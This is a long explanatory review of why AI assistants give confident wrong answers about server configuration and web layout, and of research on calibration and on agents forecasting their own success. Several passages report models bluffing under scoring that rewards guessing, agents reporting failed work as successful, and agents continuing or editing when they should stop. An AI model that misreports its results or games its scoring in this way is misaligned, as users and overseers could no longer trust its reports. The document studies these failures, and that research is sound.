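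Invented settings are harder to notice than wrong commands. The settings for a systemd service are in a unit file, and systemd logs a warning and ignores any line with an unknown setting, much as a browser ignores a misspelt CSS property. `systemd-analyze verify` shows these warnings. On FreeBSD, `sysrc nginx_enabled=YES` writes a setting that nothing reads, because the correct name is `nginx_enable`.

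The evidence that assistants make these mistakes is anecdotal. The clearest dated report comes from mzajc, a Hacker News user, who in September 2025 asked ChatGPT what a colon means at the start of a command in a unit file's `ExecStart=` line. The colon stops systemd from replacing variables such as `$PATH` with their values. ChatGPT "kept giving me convincing yet incorrect answers", mzajc wrote, without quoting any of them or naming the model. Another user suggested asking the model where to find the answer instead, and pointed to the systemd.service manual page. mzajc liked the idea but replied that the colon was undocumented. The manual page does list it, among the special prefixes for commands, so naming that page would have been more useful than the answers ChatGPT gave.

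That anecdote concerns the meaning of real syntax, not an assistant choosing OpenRC where it needed systemd or inventing a unit-file setting. Platform errors also occur in generated code for Ansible, a tool that configures many machines at once, and benchmarks there give a better idea of how common they are.

### Pointing the model to the manual

FreeBSD users have complained for some time about answers that apply to Linux instead. In *What to do, if chatgpt gives a wrong answer* (2025), a message sent to a FreeBSD mailing list on 11 October, a user who signs as Franz wrote that ChatGPT very often gave wrong answers about FreeBSD. Franz asked whether the project had a plan to improve them and passed on some suggestions from ChatGPT, such as rating bad answers and keeping a public list of errors. One suggestion included a sample correction that was itself wrong. It said to build a package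 with the option `-p` of the command `pkg`, but FreeBSD uses the subcommand `pkg create`.

Christos Margiolis, one of the project's developers, replied that FreeBSD already had documentation and real people to ask, and that improving ChatGPT would waste scarce resources. Dag-Erling Smørgrav, another developer, advised Franz to stop asking ChatGPT because it produces "something that has the shape of an answer" with no effort to ensure that the answer is correct.

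A user called vermaden was more hopeful. On 14 October vermaden gave ChatGPT the URLs of the FreeBSD Handbook and the online manual pages, told it to base everything on them, and then asked how to set a network address "with ip command". The question was misleading because `ip` is a Linux command. ChatGPT correctly replied that FreeBSD has no such command and uses `ifconfig` instead.

Daniel Kalchev objected that a user who made a typing error would get a detailed explanation of how to configure the typo. Kalchev added that anyone who can phrase the question properly probably knows the answer already, and that the right response would be to direct the user to the documentation. vermaden answered that ChatGPT is a good place to start and that "then happens the important part - you verify". Another participant joked in reply that one should also instruct ChatGPT not to hallucinate.

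Kalchev's first objection is a prediction that nobody in the thread tested. ChatGPT had just rejected one false premise, though it might have handled a misspelt option differently. His second objection is stronger, because vermaden knew that `ip` was wrong and could recognise the right answer. But it doesn't apply to every user. Someone who has spent years on Linux can ask a clear question about FreeBSD without knowing the answer, and needs to be told that "there is no ip command".

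The exchange is weak evidence that the instruction helped. vermaden didn't post an answer to the same question without the instruction, and the question itself named FreeBSD. It's also unclear whether ChatGPT opened the two sites. It praised the decision to rely on them, but it could have written both the praise and the correct command from its training. The earlier experiment with page addresses and stylesheets is a reason not to assume that a chatbot has read a page just because someone gave it the address.

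Uploading the manual page removes some of that doubt. An undated post on the FreeBSD forums, *Improve Your ChatGPT FreeBSD Queries*, recommends uploading the page and the user's configuration as files, then asking ChatGPT whether the page contains the option. The user can look for the option in the same page, which takes time but requires less expertise than judging a command from memory.

Standing instructions may also help. In another undated thread, *FINAL*, a user tired of Claude's Linux habits added a reminder to their profile that FreeBSD is not another Linux, and thought it helped. A second user had corrected other assistants in conversation. The assistants said they had learned their lesson but made the same mistake the next time, insisting on the bash shell. The two experiences are compatible, because a profile normally applies to every new conversation, while a correction may be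 lost when the conversation ends.

Several readers of the Fedora article wanted the same remedy. Duffy agreed that she could have instructed the model to prefer Fedora-specific answers or connected it to a searchable copy of Fedora's documentation. That would probably have replaced apt with dnf. It is less likely to have corrected the rest of the answer, because a distribution's handbook is unlikely to list a Wi-Fi driver's parameters or explain why its buffers run late. For those details, the model would have needed the driver's source code and Qiang's patch, as well as a way to detect that it needed them. An undated guide for FreeBSD developers, *A Developer's Guide to Generative AI in FreeBSD*, warns that AI tools invent command-line flags and sound just as confident when they are wrong, so users can't judge from an answer's tone which parts to look up.

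We still have only impressions of how often any of this happens on FreeBSD. In April 2026 Justin Sherrill suggested to a New York user group that someone measure how well models answer questions about the BSD systems, the family that includes FreeBSD. In the message, quoted in *the BSDs in the AI Age* (Rosamond, 2026), Sherrill imagined that such a test might find a model advising a user to check the systemd settings on a machine that has no systemd.

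## Why a model may answer confidently on an unfamiliar task

A model may tell a FreeBSD user to check the systemd settings, though FreeBSD doesn't use systemd, because its developers' tests gave no credit for answering "I don't know", or because systemd dominates the text it was trained on. A model that breaks a page layout may have learned the CSS rules well but never seen the pages they produce. These explanations are compatible, but they suggest different remedies. If scoring is the cause, developers should penalise wrong answers. If the model is defaulting to the most common platform, naming the user's platform should help. If it can't see the rendered page, it needs access to a browser.

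### When guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare a language model to a student taking an exam with no deduction for wrong answers. A right answer scores 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. A guess with probability p of being right scores p on average, so guessing never lowers the expected score. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined use this kind of scoring. One is SWE-bench, where a model tries to fix real software bugs and is scored on whether its patches pass the tests, so a failed patch scores the same as an admission that the model couldn't find the bug.

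Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence the examiner wants. A guess then earns p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) on average. This is above zero when p(1 − t) is greater than (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. Answering therefore pays only when the chance of being right exceeds t. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2, which doesn't match its own formula.)

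| Chance of being right | Average score with no penalty | Average score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

"I don't know" scores 0 under both rules.

Benchmark scores can shape models because developers use them to choose training data and methods and to decide which model to release. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai et al., *Nature*, April 2026) shows how accuracy scores could block an improvement. Kalai and colleagues had GPT-5 answer each of 4,326 factual questions twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. Abstaining lowered its accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer comparing accuracy would reject the change. When each wrong answer lost a point, the same change raised its score from 0.05 to 0.28.

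Based on the grading argument, we would expect GPT-5 to submit steadily, as it did in Mehta's experiment, but a prompt that asks for a patch might have the same effect. The argument is also a better explanation for why a model answers than for why it sounds confident, because SWE-bench gives a patch the same score whether the accompanying message is "this fixes the bug" or "this may fix the bug".

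*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025), a published reply, rejects the comparison with a student. It argues that a language model never chooses whether to answer, because it only computes the next token. On this view, incentives can change the style of the output, but the model must still produce output.

Rewards can make a model say "I don't know" more or less often. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on school maths problems by reinforcement learning. In this method, a program scores the model's answers and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. Before training, the model was right 70.1% of the time when it answered, so the break-even penalty for a wrong answer, at which answering and declining would score the same on average, was 0.701/0.299, or about 2.34 points. With a quarter of that penalty, the trained model declined 1% of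 the test problems in one run and 3% in another. With four times the penalty, it declined at least 99% in both runs, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training. At a penalty of about 2.9, slightly above break-even, it still answered 94%, because training had raised its accuracy past the 75% or so needed to make answering worthwhile.

This is good evidence that scoring can produce or suppress guessing, but weaker evidence that it teaches a model to recognise which questions it can answer. The derivation assumes a separate chance of being right for each question, yet the heavily penalised models stopped answering easy problems as well as hard ones.

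In another of Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments, a code model with 3 billion parameters judged whether Python functions were correct. The answer "buggy" earned a reward only if the model also supplied an input that exposed the bug, while "correct" earned a smaller fixed reward without being checked. When looking for bugs earned slightly less on average than answering "correct", the share of buggy functions that the model labeled buggy fell from 66% to zero within 20 training steps. When it earned three times as much, the model labeled 93% of the buggy functions buggy, but it labeled only 45% of the correct ones correct. A coding agent's report that it has fixed a page is much like the unchecked "correct" if nobody opens the page. The experiments used small models and specially designed rewards, so they can't establish that any commercial assistant was trained with such a reward.

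*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name two causes, a model's inability to retrieve a fact and its reward for not abstaining, but don't separate them experimentally. Bottman and Oblomkov come closer to separating them in a logic task. After training had made models bluff on nearly every problem of one type, a simple classifier using their internal activations could still distinguish the two types of problem, even though the models' answers no longer reflected the difference. An assistant that recommends apt on Fedora might likewise have information that its answer doesn't reflect, or it might have learned the wrong association, and the answer would look the same in either case.

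If scoring in training encourages guessing, stating a different scoring rule in the prompt might discourage it. Kalai and colleagues tried this with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four declined more questions as the stated threshold rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 each scored below zero, worse than if it had declined every question.

The threshold had little effect on smaller models. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on factual questions. At a threshold of 0.75, adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of questions they declined from 20% to 91%. With that instruction, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the share by less than a percentage point. At 0.5, the models answered only 7% of the questions. Moon also tested an external rule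 that released an answer only if a recalibrated estimate of its correctness exceeded the threshold. At 0.5, this rule released answers to 46% of the questions, and 71% of those were right, so the instruction had suppressed many answers worth giving.

Getting a model to abstain when it would be wrong may be even harder in programming than in other domains. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* reports that explicit instructions to abstain didn't reliably make four open code models decline the tasks they got wrong.

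### The commonest platform

Suppose that 90% of the service instructions in a model's training text are for systemd, and that 90% of users run it. (Both figures are invented.) A thousand people ask how to start nginx at boot without naming their system. If the model always gives the systemd command, it is right for 900 of them, so a stated confidence of 90% would be perfectly calibrated, even though the answer is wrong for every Alpine user among the other 100.

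Penalising errors wouldn't necessarily stop a model from guessing. With a penalty of 3, the systemd answer earns 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 on average, which is still better than the 0 for "I don't know". Declining would score better only if the penalty exceeded 9, which corresponds to a confidence threshold above 0.9. The most useful reply is to ask which init system the machine runs, but Kalai and colleagues note that binary scoring gives no credit for requesting clarification.

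If this account is right, wrong answers should tend to suit the common platform, and they should mostly disappear when the user names a rare one, because instructions that mention Alpine mostly use OpenRC. The correct answer to vermaden's FreeBSD question fits this account. The apt commands for Duffy's Fedora laptop fit it only if the familiar Debian commands influenced the model more than a single word in the tool output did. A proper test would give a model the same request many times, with the platform left out, named in the request, or present only in tool output.

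In related experiments, coding agents failed to act on information available to them. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) tested agents on reports of bugs that had already been fixed. The agents had the project's full history and could run the code, but they still made unnecessary edits in 35% to 65% of cases. A prompt that let them choose between abstaining and fixing reduced those edits, but it also made them leave some broken code unfixed.

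Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, added obstacles to otherwise solvable repair tasks, including some that only outside help could remove. They collected 19,371 runs from eight frontier models. Nearly every run that needed help gathered enough evidence of the obstacle, yet 34.0% continued until the budget ran out. A tool for requesting help cut that share to 6.7%, an effect similar to that of Moon's extra line. Neither experiment compared a common platform with a rare one, and a general bias towards continuing would explain both results.

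The invented Wi-Fi parameters need a different explanation based on frequency, because the model wasn't substituting a common platform's command for a rare one. Kalai and colleagues analyse facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. They prove that just after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to imitate text, the share of such facts it gets wrong should be at least roughly the share that appears exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, at least about 20% of its answers about birthdays should be wrong. The names of a driver's parameters are arbitrary in much the same way. But the theorem depends on the pretrained model being well calibrated, and later training can change how often the model guesses.

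### Familiar code, unseen result

CSS is abundant in training text, so rarity can't be the main reason for broken layouts. A layout can break when ordinary declarations are combined with a window size and content that the stylesheet doesn't specify. Suppose a row built with flexbox, a common CSS layout method, has a sidebar fixed at 300 pixels and a main column that fills the rest. In a window 1,000 pixels wide, the main column gets 700 pixels. On a 390-pixel phone it should get 90. But if its text includes an unbroken web address 400 pixels wide, the browser won't by default shrink the column below that width. The row is then 700 pixels wide, and the page scrolls sideways by 310 pixels.

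A manual page can supply the command a FreeBSD user needs, but no manual gives the width of the longest address on this particular web page. The model has to work out the width or get a browser to measure it.

In *Why AI Sucks At Front End*, an undated post on nerdy.dev, Google Chrome engineer Adam Argyle gives four reasons why AI does poor front-end work. He draws them from experience and offers no experiments to support them.

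In the 2026 PodRocket episode *AI still sucks at frontend with Adam Argyle*, Argyle complained that models were trained on old pages. He guessed that modern CSS made up about 5% of the CSS in their training data, and said they rarely write grid, a newer layout method, unless asked. Old training data explains dated code better than broken layouts, since today's browsers still support the older methods. Argyle also finds that supplying documentation doesn't guarantee modern CSS, so a gap in knowledge is probably not the whole explanation.

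Argyle also argues that a language model cannot see the page. In his mock exchange, a model replies that it has built a perfectly crafted interface, the user points out a gaping hole where an icon should be, and the model answers "You're absolutely right". A commenter, fry69, objected that models have been able to process images for some time. Argyle had already written in his post that screenshots help little, and he said on the podcast that browser tools and repeated screenshots are still not enough.

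They may both be right. A screenshot shows that something is wrong, but the cause may be a missing declaration on a containing box several levels up. In Summers's case, an annotated screenshot misled Claude, and a list of box measurements revealed the cause. Giving a model screenshots and giving it measurements are therefore separate remedies, and an experiment that supplies both can't show which one helped.

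Argyle's third reason is that models lack information about why people make particular design decisions. For example, Claude's last proposal for the Logfire scrollbar would have broken longer pages. A user can explain the purpose of a design in the prompt, but few would think to mention that pages should scroll.

The remaining reason is that web developers don't control where their code runs. A Python programmer can choose the version of the language, but a web developer has to write for whatever browser, window size, input device and preferences the visitor has. This makes the task harder for people as well.

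fry69 had an answer to the complaint about old material too: training filters the poor examples and rewards only the better results. That depends on something being able to recognise a better layout, and a page, as Summers complained, is harder to test than a function. If a developer's scoring never checks the rendered page, a broken layout can earn as much as a sound one, and "fixed" becomes an unchecked verdict like the one that Bottman and Oblomkov rewarded. That would make poor feedback during training a cause of confident layout errors even when the assistant later has a browser, but it remains a conjecture about how developers score generated pages.

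## Experiments comparing stated confidence with correctness

Expected calibration error (ECE) is a common measure of calibration. To calculate it, researchers group answers with similar confidence and find the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group. They then average these differences, giving larger groups more weight.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions with these results:

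| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Difference | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 42 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 22 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.4 |

The ECE is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14, where zero is perfect calibration. This model is overconfident in both groups, but an underconfident model could get the same score because the formula uses the absolute difference between confidence and accuracy.

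A low ECE can also be misleading. The model got 64 of the 100 questions right, so if it had stated 0.64 every time, its ECE would be zero, but nobody could use its confidence to tell right answers from wrong ones. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* calls this problem "bucket collapse". Researchers therefore often also report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The model in the table scores only 0.58, because half of its wrong answers have a confidence of 0.9.

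### Overconfidence in rare languages

The Dunning-Kruger effect is the tendency of people with little skill at something to overestimate their ability. In October 2025, *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* looked for a similar pattern in six models, including GPT-4o and the much smaller Phi-3, using multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages. To measure absolute confidence, it had each model give a number from 0 to 1 along with its answer. To measure relative confidence, it showed the model two questions at a time and had it choose the one it was more confident of answering. It then used rating systems like those for chess players to turn these choices into a score for each question.

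The main finding was that models overestimated themselves most in languages where they did badly, typically rare ones such as COBOL, Prolog and Ceylon. In Python and JavaScript, their confidence was close to their accuracy or below it. The paper reports correlations between overconfidence and language rarity of 0.797, 0.741 and 0.683, depending on the popularity ranking, and 0.734 in a test where models wrote code in eight languages.

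These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. The paper defines overconfidence as confidence minus accuracy, but its main tables correlate accuracy with absolute confidence minus relative confidence. That correlation is 0.775, and the paper concludes that overestimation is higher for the models and languages with better performance. This conclusion fits poorly with the paper's headline finding. The difference between the two confidence scores is also hard to interpret. The rating step rescales the relative scores so that the lowest-rated question gets 0 and the highest gets 1, so a relative score of 0.7 doesn't mean a 70% chance of being right.

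The rarity correlations have another problem. They relate rarity to confidence alone, so they can't show overconfidence without the accuracy figures.

Some of the numbers may also be copying errors. The same three coefficients (0.775, 0.640 and 0.592) appear for the 37 languages, for the six models and for a comparison on eight languages. The languages and the models also have the same p-value, the probability of a correlation that strong arising by chance, of about 0.00000002. That value fits a correlation of 0.775 across 37 points, but with six points the p-value would be about 0.07.

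The better evidence is in the paper's plots of confidence against accuracy, which it describes as showing its main pattern, that overconfidence rises as accuracy falls. But this pattern would appear even if the model stated the same confidence in every language, because overconfidence is confidence minus accuracy. A model that always states 0.8, for example, is overconfident by 0.4 in a language where it is right 40% of the time and underconfident by 0.1 in one where it is right 90% of the time. The paper lists a purely statistical effect among three possible explanations.

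The explanation matters more to a developer than to a user. Whatever the explanation, a user who has learned from Python that the model's 0.8 answers are nearly always right will be misled by a 0.8 on a COBOL program that has a 40% chance of working. A developer could correct a constant score without retraining the model, by measuring its accuracy in COBOL and displaying 0.4 there. GPT-4o and Phi-3 both date from 2024, so the size of their errors is a poor guide to models in December 2026.

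### Secure code and working code

Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, studied whether models' confidence in the security of their code was justified. In February 2026, they had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Next write 36,000 programs for 100 Python tasks, each designed to invite a particular vulnerability. They tested whether each program worked and whether an attack on it succeeded, and asked the model how likely its code was to be secure. The average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.46 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.25 for Gemini and 0.41 for Qwen. Token probabilities, available for the first two models, were less well calibrated, with an ECE of about 0.80.

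However, the prompt told the model to assume that its code passed the functional tests, while the researchers counted every program that failed those tests as insecure. A model could correctly judge that its program had no vulnerability and still look overconfident because a missing import made the program fail. When Siddiq and colleagues removed the programs that didn't work, the ECE fell by about a third, to 0.29, 0.15 and 0.29.

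The same issue affects their results on larger projects, where the models had to fix real vulnerabilities in existing code. For GPT-4o-mini, one analysis gives an ECE of 0.66 on these projects, but only 0.50 when it includes just the patches that built successfully, barely above the 0.46 for self-contained programs. For Gemini, the ECE among patches that built was 0.52, about twice its ECE on self-contained programs, so failed builds don't explain all of the increase.

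All three models were worse at estimating whether their code would work than whether it was secure. For GPT-4o-mini, the ECE was 0.55 to 0.59 for working code and 0.40 to 0.43 for security. Siddiq and colleagues suggest this is because many vulnerabilities are visible in the code, but whether a program runs depends on libraries, configuration and other conditions the model has no access to. The same could be true of a command for an unfamiliar Linux machine or a stylesheet for a page the model wasn't given, but they tested neither.

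The paper also understates how often GPT-4o-mini's high-confidence programs were insecure. It reports that about 33% of programs with a stated confidence above 0.8 were insecure, but its figure of 33.9% is the share of all programs that were both insecure and given a confidence of at least 0.8. Only about 14% of all programs were secure, so even if every secure program had high confidence, about 70% of the high-confidence programs would be insecure by the paper's definition.

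### Finding the doubtful line

Duffy's Wi-Fi repair plan mixed a real log message with two invented driver parameters, so she needed to know which lines to check. A single confidence score for the whole answer would have been of limited use. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* tested ways to give each line its own probability of being right.

GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote Python functions, and hidden tests identified the faulty ones. Stronger models then repaired each faulty function with as small a change as they could find, and the lines they changed counted as wrong. In one example, the only error was a single ">=". These are the results for GPT-4o's code:

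| Method | Source of the confidence | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | The least likely token in the line | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| Resampling | Whether the line recurs in other attempts | 0.72 | 0.20 |
| Stated confidence | The model's own rating of the line | 0.75 | 0.26 |
| Probe | A classifier trained on a small model's internal activations | 0.76 | 0.05 |

GPT-4o's own ratings ranked its lines of code almost as well as the probe did, but they were much less accurate as probabilities. The probe also works when a company hides the internals of the model that wrote the code, because it reads the finished code with a separate model of only half a billion parameters.

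But the probe did much worse on unfamiliar collections of problems. When the researchers trained it on three collections and tested it on the fourth, its AUROC fell to between 0.55 and 0.67. The probe may also have reached its original 0.76 partly by recognising which collection a problem came from, since GPT-4o solved 85% of the problems in one collection and only 24% in another. The harder collection contained functions from popular GitHub projects, which are closer to the code people ask assistants to write.

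### Deciding which answers to accept

With reliable confidence scores, an assistant could answer when its confidence was high and otherwise defer to a person or another tool. *Beyond Confidence* tested whether correcting a model's calibration improves this choice. Seven code models classified functions by whether they had defects or vulnerabilities, and the researchers applied three standard corrections to 13 measures of uncertainty. For one measure on an older model, CodeBERT, correction reduced the expected calibration error from 12.9% to about 2.2%. But the score measuring accuracy as the model deferred its least certain answers stayed at about 0.754.

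The example with 100 questions shows why. Suppose a developer replaces each stated confidence with the actual accuracy, so 0.9 becomes 0.70 and 0.6 becomes 0.55. The ECE is now zero, but the ranking hasn't changed. A user who accepts only the 60 more confident answers still gets 42 right and 18 wrong. But the user now knows that these answers are right only 70% of the time, which might be reason enough to check them all.

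Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *When to Answer and When to Defer*, propose that a system respond to uncertainty according to its cause. If the request lacks information, the system should add it. If the model doesn't know a library, the system should supply the documentation. If the task is beyond the model, the system should break it into smaller parts, and decline if that doesn't help. This would suit system administration, where an assistant could look up the init system before choosing a command.

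Rathnasuriya and Yang have so far tested calibration but not the tools. On short Python problems, a correction that gave extra weight to wrong answers reduced DeepSeek-Coder-7B's expected calibration error from 0.223 to 0.072. When a fifth of the answers were deferred, accuracy on the rest was above 70%, but they don't report accuracy without deferral, so it is unclear how much the deferral rule helped.

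A deferral rule also has to work on new kinds of tasks. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) tested this in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, using Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, the model in Duffy's demonstration. Each model gave a yes-or-no verdict on whether its own programs were correct, and the researchers trained predictors to estimate whether that verdict was right. They then tested the predictors on a different programming language or benchmark.

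The most promising predictor used only the part of the model's internal state that controlled its verdict. The researchers found this part by copying pieces of the state from one judgement into another and checking which ones changed the verdict. For Qwen, this predictor had a higher AUROC than the model's own yes-or-no probability, by 0.11 in the training language and 0.09 in a new one. The advantage was not consistent in gpt-oss-20b, and no predictor of the verdict's correctness transferred reliably between benchmarks.

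Predictors of whether the program itself was correct transferred better between benchmarks, largely because they identified problems the model tended to fail. They had limited ability to rank several programs written for the same problem. Such a predictor could help a user judge whether a task is hard, but would be less help in deciding whether a particular program works.

### Agents forecasting their own success

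An agent may run commands for a long time before anyone sees the result, so a forecast of success at the start could prevent a wasted attempt. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* collected forecasts for 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which requires changes to several files in a software project. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) used two sets of command-line tasks, the 100-task TBLite and the harder, 89-task Terminal-Bench 2.1. Of these experiments, *Blind Spots* is the closest to system administration because terminal agents' work includes configuring systems and managing services.

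| Model | Tasks | Average forecast | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | SWE-bench Pro | 70% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | SWE-bench Pro | 64% | 27% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | SWE-bench Pro | 99% | 22% |
| GLM-5.2 | TBLite | 86% | 73% |
| Tmax-9B | TBLite | 77% | 55% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | TBLite | 80% | 42% |
| GLM-5.2 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 77% | 62% |
| Tmax-9B | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 56% | 32% |
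| Qwen3.5-9B | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 63% | 22% |

Most of these forecasts are the sum of the actual success rate and the reported overconfidence, so they may be off by a point. The two groups aren't directly comparable, because the SWE-bench Pro agents could read the project's files before forecasting, while the terminal agents saw only the task description.

On TBLite, the three models' forecasts were within 9 points of one another, although their success rates differed by as much as 31 points. These forecasts resemble those of the model that always states 0.8. On the token-auth-websocket task, both GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B forecast an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

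The forecasts were somewhat informative. Qwen3.5-9B gave itself an 18% chance of success on another task, mlflow-register, and succeeded once in 32 attempts. But when Suvarna and colleagues later showed it the logs of those attempts, it rated 31 of them as successes. Its judgement was much less accurate after the attempts, when a user would be reading its completion report, than before them.

Reviewing finished work didn't clearly help the larger models either. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, a second copy of each model reviewed the patch. AUROC was slightly lower after the work than before it for all three models (0.55 versus 0.64 for Claude), but with only 100 tasks these differences could be due to chance. Midway estimates were no better. Three-quarters of the way through, Claude's average estimate had fallen to 17%, below its actual success rate, but the drop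 was similar in successful and failed runs.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* found the opposite trend in Claude Sonnet models, which became more confident as they worked through 499 bug-fixing tasks. This may be because those models estimated their own chances of success during the work, while the midway estimates for Opus 4.5 came from a separate copy reviewing an unfinished run.

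Asking the reviewer to look for bugs was more useful. One failed patch for the OpenLibrary project added a field to the list of data to fetch, but a later function would leave that field out of the response. An ordinary reviewer gave the patch an 85% chance of being correct, while a reviewer prompted to find bugs noticed the omission and gave it 25%. Across all the tasks, this prompt reduced the ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2 Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. GPT's estimates fell about equally for good and bad patches, so the prompt only lowered its confidence overall. Claude's fell by 0.16 for bad patches and 0.08 for good ones, which suggests that it found some real faults, though the difference could be due to chance.

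Some models become more cautious after failing. In another experiment, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* offered models nine programming jobs in sequence, paying a dollar for each success and charging a dollar for each failure. Each job had a 50% chance of being within the model's ability. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of the jobs and making more money. GPT-4.1 hardly changed how many it accepted and roughly broke even. Sonnet's AUROC didn't improve, so it had learned to take fewer risks without getting better at telling which jobs it could do.

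Training can help agents choose which tasks to attempt. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded agents for confidence that matched their eventual results, mainly using 7-billion-parameter models in text-based games. Much like the predictors that recognised hard programming problems, the agents learned to recognise earlier which tasks they would fail, but not which attempts at the same task would fail.

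External controls on a model may work better than feedback on its calibration. Wang (2026), in *MIRROR*, tested 16 models on a range of subjects and found that showing them their own calibration scores made no significant difference, while external controls on when a model could act reduced the rate of confident failures from 60% to 14%.

None of these experiments measured calibration on CSS layout or reported it separately for server configuration. The terminal results combine system administration with other work, including software engineering and machine learning. The 37 languages in the Dunning-Kruger study include Bash, the command language of many Linux systems, but multiple-choice questions about Bash don't test whether a model can choose the right command for a particular machine. The experiments also leave out the strongest closed models of December 2026.

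A CSS experiment could ask a model how likely its page is to display correctly at several window widths, then open the page in a browser at each width. Scoring the result automatically is difficult because it requires a definition of "correctly" that excludes a page with a screenshot pasted in as its background.

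## Benchmarks of web page layout

Guo, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Does It Render Everywhere?*, opened model-generated pages on several devices and recorded which ones broke, but they didn't ask the models how likely the pages were to work. Layout benchmarks generally measure how often models fail, but rarely how confident the models were.

### Right on a laptop, broken on a phone

Guo and colleagues took 60 existing web pages and had eight generators rebuild each one from a screenshot. They prompted GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash directly, and also ran each model inside DCGen, a research tool that generates a page in parts and then assembles them. The other two generators were the commercial tools Cursor and v0. They analysed 203 of the rebuilt pages, after discarding those that were blank, malformed or unsuitable for comparison and setting some aside for a later test.

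The researchers opened each page in nine combinations of browser and device, six on desktop computers and three on phones. Two people with experience in web development compared every version with the one in Chrome on Windows. They accepted sensible rearrangements for small screens, but not missing, overlapping or cut-off content. By this standard, 139 of the 203 pages (68%) failed in at least one combination.

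| Generator | Pages analysed | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, prompted directly | 43 | 100% |
| GPT-5.1 in DCGen | 28 | 93% |
| GPT-4 in DCGen | 25 | 84% |
| Cursor | 14 | 79% |
| Gemini 3 Flash in DCGen | 18 | 50% |
| GPT-4, prompted directly | 23 | 43% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, prompted directly | 33 | 42% |
| v0 | 19 | 26% |
| Human authors | 60 | 40% |

The 68% failure rate depends heavily on the mix of generators and would be 60% without the 43 pages from GPT-5.1 prompted directly. However, the human-written pages came from only one of the two collections that supplied the originals, and the generators failed 78% of the time on that collection, so the gap between generated and human-written pages may be wider than 68% against 40%. The paper doesn't explain why GPT-5.1 did so much worse than the older GPT-4.

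Almost all the layout failures were on phones. Of the generated pages, 67.5% failed solely because the device changed, and only 1% failed solely because of differences between desktop browsers. Among the incompatible versions, 88.3% had a fault that affected the whole page. The most common was a desktop layout shrunk until the text was too small to read (42.1%). Faults in a single element, such as a stretched picture, appeared in 13.4%, and some versions had both kinds.

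The leading cause was a missing or misused viewport tag, a line in the page's head section. Guo and colleagues found this error in 46% of the failing pages. If the tag is missing, a phone's browser typically lays the page out 980 pixels wide, as if for a desktop, and then shrinks it to fit. On a phone 390 pixels wide, everything appears at about 40% of its intended size, so 16-pixel text looks like 6-pixel text. Desktop browsers ignore the tag, so a person or an agent who checks the page on a laptop will see no difference with or without it.

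Other pages had rows that couldn't wrap onto a second line (29.5%) or fixed dimensions (19.4%). A box fixed at 1,200 pixels fits in the 1,280-pixel desktop window that Guo and colleagues used, but it is three times as wide as a phone screen. Although 97.5% of the generated code contained at least one construct for adaptable layouts, usually flexbox, the models evidently didn't make the whole layout adaptable.

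The usual quality scores don't detect any of this because they compare a page with its original in one window. Every page from GPT-5.1 prompted directly failed, although those pages had the best colour match of any generator.

The prompts didn't mention phones, however. Guo and colleagues think asking for compatibility could improve the results, so 68% is best read as the failure rate when users don't ask for it.

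### Repairing a known fault

Lei, Che and colleagues (2026), in *WebCompass*, tested repair as well as generation. They started with 50 sound website designs and had a language model insert faults of 11 types, chosen after a review of more than 200 community submissions and bug reports. Seven types concern the visual layout:

- one element covering another
- elements crowded together
- text running into its neighbours
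- elements out of line
- too little contrast between text and background
- content overflowing its container
- distorted sizes

The rest concern the structure of the HTML, missing attributes and controls that no longer respond.

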